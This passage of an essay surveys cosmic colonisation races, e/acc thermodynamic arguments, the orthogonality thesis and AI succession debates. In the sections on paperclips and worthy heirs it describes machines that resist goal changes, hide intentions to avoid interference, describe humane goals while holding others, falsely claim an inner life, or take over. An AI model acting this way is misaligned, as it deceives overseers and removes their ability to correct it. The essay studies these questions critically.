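| One part in a trillion | 4 days | 49.96% |
| One part in ten billion | 1 year | 46% |
| One part in a billion | 10 years | 12.5% |
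| One part in a hundred million | 100 years | About 0.01% |

Shulman's conclusion would still hold if his estimate were a hundred times too low, but not if it were ten thousand times too low. Chance might widen this margin, since meteorites, detours and the uneven spacing of stars could shift arrival times by centuries, and a ten-year delay would then rarely decide who arrived first. The margin is much smaller for two factions on the same planet, because neither is significantly closer to any star. The slower faction would need luck or an earlier launch to arrive first.

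The calculation also depends on the race ending. With unlimited space, any speed advantage would eventually let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians and take almost everything. But because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within some billions of light years can be reached, so Shulman thinks selection for speed has limited time to work.

Colonists who waited until the race ended would lose some energy. A star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so many would burn out during a race across the reachable universe. But fusing hydrogen into helium releases less than 1% of the energy in the hydrogen's mass, and the smallest stars last for trillions of years. Colonies too far behind to help the frontier could also start living good lives before the race ended.

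Hanson commented on Shulman's post that settlers who controlled a large part of the initial frontier could indeed control much of what remained unburnt, if they were patient enough to first compete as aggressively as everyone else. He thought this would take "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Digital copies can also be checked against one another for errors, so their goals should mutate far less often than genes do.

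One commenter asked whether the probes themselves might suffer. In the earlier example, 1,023 of every 1,024 seeds fail in flight, much as most young trout die soon after hatching. If a failing seed felt anything like starvation, the race could be terrible for its participants. Shulman replied that engines, fuel and shielding leave a probe little room for computing. Any minds that eventually lived at the oases would have far more energy to run on, so he expected their welfare to matter more.

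### How much energy is extra speed worth?

To keep up, the Eudaimonians must use as much energy as the Locusts do, at least for a while. If that took most of the energy in every galaxy, they would have little left when the race ended. The table shows the kinetic energy a probe needs, as a multiple of the energy contained in its mass, and how far behind a beam of light it would arrive after crossing 100,000 light years.

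| Speed, as a share of light speed | Energy of motion | Delay behind light |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.3 | 11,000 years |
| 99% | 6 | 1,000 years |
| 99.9% | 21 | 100 years |
| 99.99% | 70 | 10 years |

Each further step uses several times as much energy and saves a tenth as much time as the one before. The last step gains only 90 years, but that is enough to matter in a contest where the first arrival takes everything. Over five billion light years, the same step would save about 4.5 million years. Sandberg (2018) calculates in *Space races* that, over a billion light years, a speed increase of one part in a billion would be worth delaying the launch by a year.

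Diminishing returns alone would therefore not stop the race, but physical limits might. At 86% of light speed, the thin gas between the stars heats the front of a probe with about 46 kilowatts per square metre. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at about 99.7% of light speed, and a long, thin cylinder at about 99.995%. Dust grains would also hit the probe with explosive force. A probe that brakes with its own rocket must carry fuel as well. To stop from 99.5% of light speed, it must set out with about 20 times the mass it delivers, even with a perfect engine. Once everyone's probes are flying as fast as they can survive, using more energy no longer helps anyone go faster.

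Reaching that limit would take little of the universe's resources. At about 96% of light speed, the mass of one solar system could supply and propel roughly 54,000 tonnes of probes for each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe. (Sandberg gives a tenth of that, but multiplying his own figures gives the larger amount.) Even if probes could survive until light from the Big Bang began to destroy them, settlers would have to harvest a region only 464 times as wide as they would for 86% of light speed. Sandberg concludes that pursuing speed would not waste a significant share of resources.

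The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* reaches the opposite conclusion because it assumes that probes can refuel on the move. A probe that lies dormant on its way to a galaxy and then spreads from star to star needs tens of thousands of years to settle the whole galaxy. A fleet that gathers matter and copies itself in flight could sweep through the whole galaxy at once, so it could start ten thousand years later and still take most of the stars. But a fast probe can use stationary matter only after bringing it up to speed, and the fleet has to throw some of the matter backwards to accelerate the rest. According to the post, the fleet would probably burn much of the reachable universe as rocket fuel.

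A commenter objected that stopping for fuel, or speeding up matter along the way, would slow the probe, so a straight flight at 99% of light speed could beat a winding one at 99.9%. The post's author accepted that gathering fuel uses a lot of energy and suggested that the fleet would rarely stop. That concession weakens the argument, because if probes compete to make as few stops as possible, they will leave most matter where it is.

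### Sending more probes

Settlers who can't fly faster can still send more probes. Sandberg allows that rivals at the speed limit might treat them as lottery tickets, each with a small chance of arriving first. In 2026 Wei Dai, who thinks an uncoordinated race could be very wasteful, offered a toy model of this contest. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If they spend amounts *a* and *b* from the first galaxy, the first player ends up with

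0.5 − *a* + *a*/(*a* + *b*)

where the last term is that player's share of the second galaxy. Each player does best by spending a quarter of a galaxy. Together they burn half of the first galaxy to divide the second equally, and each finishes with 0.75. If they had simply agreed to divide it, each would have finished with 1.

The waste grows with more players. If ten players each own a tenth of the first galaxy, they burn 90% of it under the same formula. But the formula assumes that shares are proportional to spending. If shares instead depend on spending raised to the power of 0.1, a much weaker relationship, two players burn 5% of the first galaxy rather than half. The model therefore doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about how much territory another billion probes would win.

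It also matters how quickly settlers can turn matter into energy. If they depend on starlight, they can't burn half a galaxy in time to influence the race, because stars release their energy over billions of years. Dai suggests that they might feed matter to small black holes and collect the radiation, which could be much faster. Nobody knows whether that is feasible. If it is, settlers could burn the bulk of a galaxy's resources as readily as the small part that is easy to use.

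### Defending a settled star

Shulman's plan fails if Locusts can seize a galaxy as soon as its inhabitants stop racing and start to enjoy themselves. Hanson argues in his 2008 essay that they usually couldn't, because an invader has to carry everything across interstellar space while the defenders can draw on a whole star system. Conquest would therefore use up more resources than it gained. Sandberg adds that defenders could threaten to burn their own resources rather than surrender them.

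Neither argument applies to an enemy who wants destruction for its own sake. Hanson thinks it might be practical to destroy an oasis with long-distance weapons, though not to capture its resources. Messages could also do damage. *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that a hostile AI or a harmful ideology could spread between settlements at the speed of light, even if no warship could.

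Threats raise a further problem for Shulman's plan, in which the Eudaimonians copy whatever the Locusts do until the race is over. People who work on AI call such copying strategy-stealing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that good values may be inherently less competitive than locust-like ones, partly because people with good values can't always copy a ruthless rival.

Dai illustrates the difficulty with a game between two sides, A and B. A can press a button that gives A a 60% chance of winning and otherwise ruins both sides. If A declines, B can press a similar button. If neither presses, each has a 50% chance of winning. Each side values its own victory at 3 and ruin at 0. B values A's victory at 0, but A is more generous and values B's victory at 2.

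B would press, since a 60% chance of 3 is better than a 50% chance of 3. A expects 1.8 from pressing, 1.2 from waiting for B to press, and 2 from surrendering at once. So A surrenders, and B wins everything without pressing the button.

The Eudaimonians' choice changes if a Locust victory is worth nothing to them. If A values B's victory at 0 instead of 2, A presses the button and accepts a 40% chance of ruin. So generous settlers may give in to rivals whose future looks fairly good to them, and fight rivals whose future looks empty. The second case is more dangerous for the universe as a whole.

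Strong defences would also let a civilisation that tortures its inhabitants hold its star against any attacker, just as a happy one could. A biocentrist may not mind a galaxy full of well-defended civilisations unlike our own, but a welfarist has reason to want some rules agreed before the first launch.

There may be little time to agree on rules. Hanson explains that while the region around the Earth is still growing and innovating, it can send richer and more advanced expeditions after anyone who breaks them. Once technology is the same everywhere, it will be unable to catch the fastest colonists. Sandberg, who found little waste in speed itself, warns that settlers could still waste a great deal if they lose contact with one another before agreeing on good ground rules. He estimates that using resources too early, instead of saving them for the distant future, could reduce what settlers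 achieve by a factor of 10³⁰.

Settlers could agree to divide the reachable galaxies in advance and build probes that respect the division. Verifying every probe would be the hard part, since a few that broke the agreement and kept spreading could claim a great deal of territory.

### When the race would leave nothing worthwhile

Hanson's selection effect needs many generations. His 2008 essay assumes that no seed can reliably and rapidly cross a million light years in one voyage, so lineages must stop, grow and launch again many times, and slower ones can drop out each time. An earlier paper by Armstrong and Sandberg describes probes that fly directly from one solar system to every reachable galaxy and then on to its stars. If that works, there may be only two or three generations, so selection would have little time to produce Locusts, and the values of the people who launched the first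 probes would matter far more.

Most inhabitants of a settled universe would eventually live far behind the frontier, where speed would no longer give them an advantage but careful use of energy might. They could still face the competition that Bostrom feared would eliminate consciousness, but laws can restrain competition between neighbours more easily than a race among ships already out of reach. Minds on a voyage of millions of years might also change their goals through learning, as Bostrom's uploads might, however carefully they checked their copies for errors.

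This race could leave the universe worthless in two ways. Settlers could burn up its matter, but they would need a very fast way of turning matter into energy, using more resources would have to keep winning them territory, and no agreement could hold. They could also leave the universe largely intact but empty, but the race would have to last for many generations, with hardly any colonists staying behind and no slower wave following. Hanson's 1998 paper supports the second outcome better than the first, and his later essay gives a good reason to doubt even the second.

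There would be room for worthwhile lives if the people who wanted them launched early, were slowed almost not at all by that goal, and could defend what they settled. On the total view, if these Eudaimonians settled half of the reachable universe, the result would be about half as good as if they settled all of it, as long as the Locusts' half contained nothing worse than emptiness. If the Locusts' probes suffered, that suffering would have to be subtracted from the value of the Eudaimonians' half, and with enough probes the total could be negative.

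## Effective accelerationism and the claim that physics favours intelligence

Some people who want intelligence to spread through space think that physics supports their view. They include the effective accelerationists (e/acc), who also want less regulation of technology. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they argue from how matter behaves when energy flows through it to what people ought to do.

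A writer using the pseudonym Beff Jezos wrote the notes in 2022 and referred readers to two other pseudonymous writers, Bayeslord and Swarthy. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, Forbes later revealed that Jezos was Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded the hardware company Extropic. The movement attracted investors such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, though *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, describes it as surer of what it opposed than of what it supported.

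### From matter to the "will of the universe"

Verdon's argument runs roughly like this:

1. When energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself so that it captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. (Entropy measures how far energy has spread out and become useless for doing work.)
2. Matter that copies itself captures more free energy, so this tendency produces life and evolution.
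3. Intelligence finds resources faster than evolution can, and consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.
4. Companies, states and whole economies are larger organisms made of many agents, and they adapt best through competition.
5. So the universe favours futures with bigger and smarter civilisations that capture more energy.
6. So people should follow this "will of the universe" and help to speed the process up.

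Verdon doesn't mind whether the civilisations are biological. He expects that consciousness and intelligence will have to move to other materials to reach the stars, where most free energy lies. He compares attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. He argues that we would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared its descendants. Mautner, by contrast, would count a galaxy of machines as containing no life.

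Part of Verdon's case doesn't depend on thermodynamics, and many people would accept some of it. He argues that governments can't observe or predict an economy well enough to control it, and that a mistake at the top spreads to everything below. He also cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises faster in a population whose members differ more in fitness. But fitness here means only success at spreading, and Bostrom feared that this kind of competition would eliminate conscious minds. Verdon answered that fear by claiming that unconscious rivals would lose, but he gave no evidence.

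Verdon never defines "utility", although much of his argument depends on it. Sometimes it means whatever helps an organism or a civilisation to get resources. Elsewhere it seems to be the final product, since civilisations are supposed to convert free energy "to utility at grander and grander scales". If utility is whatever helps civilisation grow, then civilisation grows in order to grow more, and a galaxy of unconscious replicators would have plenty of utility. If utility is something that people enjoy or want, Verdon has changed the subject. He began with turning free energy into entropy, and he gives no reason to think that more entropy brings more enjoyment.

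Verdon has continued to appeal to physics in later statements. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes him taunting people who want to build a god in the human image by saying that accelerationists are building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". In April 2026 he debated Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, in an a16z crypto episode. They discussed thermodynamics early on, but a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) describes a dispute about whether anyone can or should steer AI, the danger of concentrated power, and who benefits from open source. A person could agree with Verdon about all of these without believing that the universe favours anything.

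### England's equation

Verdon takes the first step of his argument from the physicist Jeremy England, who named the process dissipative adaptation. Dissipating energy means giving it off as heat.

If a collection of particles sits undisturbed at a steady temperature for long enough, the probability of each arrangement depends only on its energy, and arrangements with less energy are more likely. Sunlight, shaking or an electric current changes this, because it does work on the particles. England (2015), in *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, compares two arrangements that such driven particles might end up in. Call the starting arrangement X and the two possible outcomes Y and Z. Then

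P(X→Y) / P(X→Z) = A × B × C

where

- A = exp(−(E_Y − E_Z) / kT)
- B = P\*(Y→X) / P\*(Z→X)
- C = ⟨exp(−W/kT)⟩ over paths to Z, divided by ⟨exp(−W/kT)⟩ over paths to Y

E is the energy of an arrangement, T is the temperature, and k is a constant that makes kT the typical energy of random jostling. W is the work the outside force does along a path, and the angle brackets mean an average over all paths to that outcome.

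Factor A is the ordinary tendency towards low energy. Factor B measures how easily the particles can get from one arrangement to another. P\* is the probability that the particles return, with their motions reversed and the outside force running backwards. A high barrier between X and Y makes movement in either direction rare. So, oddly, particles are more likely to reach an outcome they could more easily have returned from.

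Verdon's argument relies on factor C, which depends on how much work the particles absorb on the way. Suppose that A and B are both 1, and that the particles absorb 5 kT of work on every path to Y and 2 kT on every path to Z. Then C is e³, and Y is about twenty times as likely as Z. But the absorption has to be reliable, not just high on average. If the particles absorb 10 kT on half the paths to Y and nothing on the other half, the average is still 5 kT, but C falls to about 0.27 and Z becomes more likely. Even in the first case, a barrier that made B one hundredth would make Z about five times as likely as Y.

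A large collection of particles has an enormous number of possible arrangements, so many of them should have about the same energy and be about equally easy to reach. England then hypothesises that, among these, the likely outcomes will be the ones whose formation reliably absorbed a lot of work. The mechanism is that a burst of energy carries the particles over a barrier they would rarely cross through jostling alone. If they then lose that energy as heat, they no longer have it to get back. As such changes accumulate, the particles come to look adapted to whatever was driving them.

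England cites two suggestive experiments on non-living matter. In one, forty conducting beads in oil, under a strong voltage, gathered into branching shapes that dissipated energy faster than their initial random arrangement. In the other, silver nanoparticles in laser light formed clumps whose response to light shifted towards the laser's wavelength. He treats such results as encouragement for a speculative idea that researchers must test in particular systems.

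Even if the hypothesis is right, it describes how a structure formed, while Verdon needs a claim about what the structure will keep doing. England warns against confusing the two. For example, a sound can make a goblet vibrate until it shatters. The shards formed because the goblet absorbed a lot of energy, but they no longer absorb much. England concludes that dissipation need not keep increasing. Goettems, Afonso and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism*, add that structures formed in this way may be especially good at either absorbing work or avoiding it.

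The equation is also very hard to use. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, an early version of the paper that Verdon relies on, give two reasons to doubt its usefulness, then try to overcome them. Finding the return probabilities requires knowing the rates of all possible transitions, and a physicist who knew those could simply simulate the system. The averages also depend mostly on paths too improbable to observe. Averaging over only the likely paths eases the second problem but not the first. A mathematics student commenting on a critique of Verdon's argument thought that the return probabilities could easily outweigh the effect of dissipation, and that nobody could tell whether they did except in very simple models.

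The idea remains a hypothesis. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) describes it as "still somewhat controversial". Goettems and colleagues tested a quantum version on a single particle that can sit in either of two wells, and found a relationship between the work it absorbs and its chance of switching wells. The result is real, but such a system is very far from a civilisation. Buchanan (2015), in *Dissipate to replicate*, noted that human societies dissipate more energy as they grow, which seems to fit England's picture at least crudely. His answer to whether a general principle explains this was "Who knows". England avoids the word "consciousness" because he finds it too loaded, according to Nautilus' *How Do You Say Life in Physics* (2016).

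### A tree, two planets and a black hole

*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, the critical LessWrong post that the student commented on, finds no mistake in England's derivation but asks whether the equation can predict where life will appear.

Imagine a tree and its soil inside an invisible wall that only radiation can cross. The leaves turn some of the sunlight that reaches them into sugar and the rest into heat. The tree later burns the sugar, and that energy becomes heat too. Without the tree, the sunlight would have warmed the soil directly. Either way, nearly all the incoming energy ends up as heat, so the tree's ability to capture light gives it no clear advantage over bare soil.

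The post's author goes further and suggests, less convincingly, that the equation favours the patch without a tree. The student objected in the comments that a healthy seed in good soil is overwhelmingly likely to grow, and that a tree does dissipate more than bare ground. The author conceded that the second point depends on details such as the colour of the soil, and added that a very dark solar panel wired to a heater might beat both. Another reader proposed drawing the wall around a region of air a hundred metres up. Sunlight passes through it, so anything there that caught the light would increase dissipation inside the wall. This is a fair reply, but it greatly weakens the claim that physics favours life, because any advantage now depends on where someone draws the boundary and can vanish when the boundary includes the ground.

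The same thing happens with a whole planet. The Earth takes in sunlight and radiates heat into space, and it did so before it had any life. Mercury has 0.38 times the Earth's radius but receives between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre, so its total is between about two thirds and one and a half times the Earth's. It therefore dissipates roughly as much energy as the Earth does, although as far as anyone knows it has never had life.

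Mercury shows that the amount of energy flowing through a planet is a poor guide to whether anything lives there. This doesn't refute England, because his equation compares outcomes for one system under one driving force, and Mercury and Earth differ in almost everything. Whether life arises depends on the chemistry, which enters the equation through energies and barriers that nobody can calculate for a planet, so a biologist who wanted to know whether silicon-based life could arise at 200°C would have to study the chemistry of silicon.

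Verdon's claim is about the universe, to which the equation doesn't apply. The equation describes a system that gives off heat to its surroundings while an outside force does work on it. The Earth qualifies because it receives energy from the Sun. As far as we know, the universe receives no energy from outside and can only use up the free energy it already has. Verdon could reply that he means planets and galaxies, each of which receives energy from somewhere else. But then the answer would differ between systems, and he could not claim a universal bias towards anything.

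If the universe did favour whatever produces most entropy, life would be a strange thing for it to pick. Supermassive black holes have more entropy than all the stars in the observable universe by over twenty orders of magnitude, and the post's author calculates that dropping nutrients into a black hole of realistic size creates more entropy than feeding them to bacteria ever could. Or suppose that a civilisation uses all the energy of the Milky Way. It notices that two black holes, each three times as massive as the Sun, are going to merge near an inhabited system, and it pushes one of them aside. With that one act it prevents more entropy than it would otherwise produce in hundreds of billions of years. (The author gives over three trillion years. If the galaxy's output is about 10³⁷ watts, the standard formula for a black hole's entropy gives about 200 billion.)

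The author allows that life might still be the arrangement that dissipates the most energy on a planet, where an enormous barrier prevents the ground from collapsing into a black hole. Even if that is true, it does not favour intelligent life in particular. By Mautner's figures, active bacteria use about a hundred times as much energy per kilogram as a human body. An industrial society uses more than the bacteria, but mostly in machines, which would use just as much if nobody enjoyed the results.

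### The plague that kills every mammal

Even if Verdon is right that matter tends to become larger and more intelligent civilisations, it does not follow that these civilisations are good. Inferring that they are would repeat Mautner's mistake of moving from what organisms do to what people should do.

Bostrom argues that being fitter does not make a winner's victory good. If a plague killed all mammals, the germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would conclude that their victory was a good thing. He uses this example against the view that it would not matter if joyless competitors replaced conscious people, because the competitors would be fitter and so deserve the world's resources. He thinks few people would say this openly, but that something like it may linger in some people's minds, perhaps as respect for the natural order.

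The example works because it doesn't dispute the facts about fitness. A person can accept that the germs won, and that physics perhaps made this very likely, and still think the outcome a catastrophe. One reader of Verdon's notes made a similar point with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills her nitrogen and phosphorus to return to the soil.

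An accelerationist might reply that germs are the wrong comparison, since the universe is supposed to favour greater intelligence and germs have none. But this reply depends on intelligence being better than germs, which would be just as true if physics favoured germs. The value therefore comes from intelligence, or from something that accompanies it, and not from thermodynamics.

It is also odd to urge people to obey a law of nature. As the LessWrong post points out, someone who has fallen out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to go along with gravity. If the universe overwhelmingly favoured smarter civilisations, they would arrive without anyone's help. If people can stop them from arriving, the bias must be fairly weak, and people may reasonably ask whether they want what it leads to. Verdon could reply that his advice is only about speed. Speed can matter a great deal, since faster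 progress might cure diseases sooner, but that argument rests on the benefit to sick people and doesn't depend on dissipative adaptation.

The position can probably be restated without the physics, as the claim that intelligence and consciousness are good and we should have more of both. Much of what Verdon writes suggests that he believes this. The argument then depends on whether the intelligence that spread would bring anything good with it.

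### Paperclips and titanium cubes

Many people who expect machines to become far more intelligent than us think this might bring nothing good. Their argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. He held that, with some exceptions, any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

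The thesis fits Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, which doesn't restrict what an agent's goals are. A chess program is a small example. It searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reversed the sign of the scores, the same search would find ingenious ways to lose. The program would be just as capable, but most players would find its goal pointless.

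A machine could reject the goal of making paperclips only if it had some other standard by which that goal was bad. People often feel that a brilliant machine would find the goal silly, but it could know that humans have such a standard without sharing it. It could read every work of moral philosophy, predict exactly which of its plans people would call wicked, and use those predictions to avoid interference.

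Some philosophers disagree. If there are moral truths, and nobody can fully understand them without being moved to act on them, then a sufficiently intelligent machine would become good. Both conditions are controversial, and the second is hard to reconcile with intelligent people who seem to know they are acting wrongly and do it anyway. But anyone who accepts both has a principled reason to reject the thesis.

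The thesis is only about what is possible, so predicting a galaxy of paperclips requires three more premises. The first is that almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather energy and materials, to stay in existence and to stop others from changing the goal. A machine with the goal of making paperclips and one with the goal of writing poetry would both begin by collecting sunlight. The second is that the machine would be powerful enough to get its way. It would then use whatever method produced the most paperclips from the available energy, and music and friendship would disappear for the same reason as under the simple life-maximiser. The third is that the machine would actually have a goal of this kind, and most of the current disagreement is about this premise.

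Yudkowsky and Soares defend it in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They replace the paperclip with a tiny titanium cube, and also consider machines with a thousand strange goals at once. Engineers produce today's systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers so that the system does better on its training tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no law that makes a system produced this way care about anybody, even if it is good at predicting and steering the world. They think the main reason to expect any particular feature in the distant future is that something will want it there. If the machines don't want happiness for its own sake, it will survive only if it is the most efficient way of doing something else, and they doubt that it is.

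They picture a region of space ten thousand light years in radius, ten thousand years from now, where machines have enclosed every star to harvest its energy, "and nobody and nothing is happy about this". Machines that started without consciousness would have no reason to acquire it, and conscious machines that didn't value consciousness might remove it if it got in the way.

Yudkowsky and Soares's case that machines will probably be unkind depends on the claim that the goals a machine might have are enormously varied and very few of them involve anyone's happiness. The lack of any guarantee that machines will be kind isn't enough, because nothing guarantees that they will be unkind either. The variety of possible goals would settle the matter if training picked goals at random. But engineers train language models on human writing and reward them for answers that people like, which might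 make humane goals much more likely than a random draw would. Training might also teach a machine to describe humane goals accurately while having different ones. Yudkowsky and Soares wouldn't be shocked if a machine ended up valuing happiness, which they regard as a less peculiar thing to value than humour, but they think it probably won't.

They think it would probably be a tragedy, compared with what we could have had, if a machine filled the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, each at maximum pleasure for ever. A hedonist who wanted this hedonium would call it a triumph. So the two sides could agree about exactly what a machine would do and still disagree about whether to stop it.

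Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Verdon that greater intelligence would probably win and spread across the stars. But on their account, his physics doesn't ensure that the result would be valuable, because a factory for titanium cubes captures free energy and turns it into heat as well as a city does. The LessWrong post makes the same complaint, that the best possible replicator might be "a mindless paperclipper".

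### Could machines be worthy heirs?

Some people who expect machines to replace us think we should welcome it, and not all their reasons depend on thermodynamics. Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, urged people in a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, to prepare for a handover instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because no single authority speaks for humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will in time gain the most power. He suggested that we could think of the machines as our offspring and be proud of them, and that we should try to give them good values, as parents do.

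Google co-founder Larry Page is often said to hold a similar view, but the evidence is second-hand. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument between Page and Elon Musk at a party. By Tegmark's account, Page argued that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things will almost certainly turn out well if we let digital minds be free. When Musk pressed him, Page called Musk speciesist, meaning that Musk treated some forms of life as inferior because they were made of silicon.

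Daniel Faggella, who runs a firm that researches the AI industry, sets a stricter test. He calls a machine a "worthy successor" only if it is so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. He wants it to be conscious and to keep developing new powers and new kinds of value. A successor could fail this test, and Faggella treats building one that does as a disaster to avoid.

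Page's charge of speciesism has some force against someone who would dismiss a happy, thoughtful machine merely because it was a machine. Bostrom wouldn't dismiss it on that ground, since he thinks silicon makes no fundamental moral difference. But the charge has no force against someone who doubts that the machine feels anything. Objecting to being killed isn't speciesist either. Someone who valued human and machine lives equally could still condemn a machine that took over by wiping people out, just as most of us would condemn humans who did that to one another.

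Whether an heir is worthy depends on both what it experiences and what it wants, and it can be good in one respect but not the other. The table shows a rough verdict under the total view, excluding effects on the people alive at the handover.

| | It wants there to be good lives | It wants only titanium cubes |
|---|---|---|
| It enjoys its existence | Very good | Good for as long as it keeps the enjoyment |
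| It feels nothing | Very good, if it creates others who feel | Worthless |

A machine that felt nothing could therefore be an excellent successor if it filled the galaxies with happy people. A conscious machine that removed its own pleasure to make more cubes could be a poor one, and if it suffered, the result would be worse than worthless. A biocentrist who values things for having ends of their own would fill in the table differently, and might find some value even in the bottom right-hand cell.

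Someone who favours a handover has to show that the machines would have good lives or create good lives, and that this would remain true while they redesigned themselves and competed with one another. Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable shows neither. It concerns who will hold power, and the germs in Bostrom's example held power too. Sutton's comparison with children is more helpful, but parents can expect a child to feel pain and affection because the child has a body and brain like theirs, and we have no such reason to expect this of a machine.

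People who oppose any handover would have to show that nobody can build a worthy machine, or that nobody could recognise one. Pointing out that a superintelligence could want paperclips isn't enough, because Faggella agrees and wants a different kind of superintelligence. Building a worthy machine would be impossible if only living things can be conscious, which some theorists believe and others deny. Recognising one is probably the harder problem for Faggella. A machine that wanted to make titanium cubes and needed our permission would have good reason to claim a rich inner life, and it would have learned from human books how to describe one.

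## Making survival likelier or making the future better

Nobody knows whether anyone can build a worthy heir, but people who care about the far future already have to decide how to spend their money and time. They could try to make intelligent life more likely to survive the next century, or try to improve the future that follows if it does. The best-known argument for putting survival first is Bostrom's.

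### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003) points out in *Astronomical Waste* that stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support happy lives, so every year without such a civilisation wastes some of it. To estimate the loss, he assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10¹³ stars. Machines built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ minds at once. If each lives for a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for every second of delay.

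That figure assumes that simulated people are conscious. If they feel nothing, a welfarist should replace it with zero. Bostrom therefore gives a second estimate based on ten billion biological people around an average star. The loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second. Both figures assume that the lives would be worth living, which he considers a modest assumption about a civilisation able to settle a supercluster.

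Bostrom argues that utilitarians should care far more about safety than about the speed of technological progress, because galaxies last for billions of years and nothing we do is likely to delay settlement by more than decades. If the resources would last a billion years at a steady rate of use, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of them. Lowering the chance of losing everything by one percentage point is worth at least as much as avoiding that delay. On this reasoning, accelerationists are right to hurry only if hurrying also makes survival likelier.

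### More than bare survival

Bostrom advised utilitarians to minimise existential risk. He later offered maxipok, a rule of thumb for anyone acting out of impartial concern: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

The rule already requires more than survival, because an existential catastrophe is one that either destroys the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduces what that life could achieve. A galaxy containing only bacteria would count, as would Bostrom's society with nobody there to benefit. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi add the case of a machine that takes over, creates a future of almost no value and conserves a few human beings, as we conserve giant pandas. They also note that human extinction need not be an existential catastrophe,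 since the potential of Earth's intelligent life might survive intact if happy and thoughtful machines replaced us.

Public missions are usually vaguer. Elon Musk has said the purpose of his rocket company, SpaceX, is to extend the light of consciousness to the stars. Neither Mautner's bacteria nor a factory for titanium cubes would achieve that, so the mission excludes two outcomes that critics fear. But a thousand planets of miserable people would achieve it, even though they would count as a disaster under Bostrom's rule.

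Maxipok treats all acceptable outcomes alike, so it gives no reason to prefer a future that achieves 95% of its potential to one that achieves 60%, if neither loss is drastic.

### Survival multiplied by value

In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published a series of essays, Better Futures, about that gap. MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, approximate the expected value of the future as

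S × F

where S is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, illustrates this with numbers close to his own views, an 80% chance of survival and a future that reaches 10% of its potential.

| | S | F | Expected value | Gain |
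|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 80% | 10% | 8% | |
| Survival becomes certain | 100% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |
| Survivors reach the best future | 80% | 100% | 80% | 72 points |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92 points |

If survival is 80% likely and a surviving civilisation would reach 10% of its potential value, raising that 10% to 100% would gain 36 times as much expected value as making survival certain. Raising it to 12.5% would gain as much as making survival certain. If survival were 99% likely and the future reached only 1% of its potential, the ratio would be 9,801 instead of 36.

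These ratios compare complete solutions, which nobody can deliver. The gap is narrower for small improvements. With MacAskill's numbers, one more percentage point of S adds 0.1 points of expected value and one more percentage point of F adds 0.8, so the ratio is 8 rather than 36. Someone who could use the same resources to raise either S by ten points or F by one should still choose S.

MacAskill gives two further reasons for trying to make the future better rather than survival likelier. Almost everyone already has a selfish reason to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but hardly anyone has one to improve the distant future, so he expects the second kind of work to be more neglected. He also suspects that a world that only just escapes extinction will tend to be badly coordinated and have a worse future than most. If such worlds reach 5% of their potential instead of 10%, making survival certain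 gains one percentage point of that potential rather than two.

However, he thinks F is probably harder to change, which he calls the strongest argument against his view. He claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

### A narrow target

The calculation depends heavily on the 10%. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define such percentages by comparing futures with gambles. A future is worth 10% if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. The best feasible future is one in which things go better than in 99.99% of the possibilities.

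Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy and free lives, war has ended, the Earth is a natural paradise and animals hardly suffer. If that future is worth only 10% as much as the best one, then an 11% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than having the utopia for certain. Most people would find this hard to believe. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and they try to show how a future could lack most of the value it might have had even if everyone living in it approved of it.

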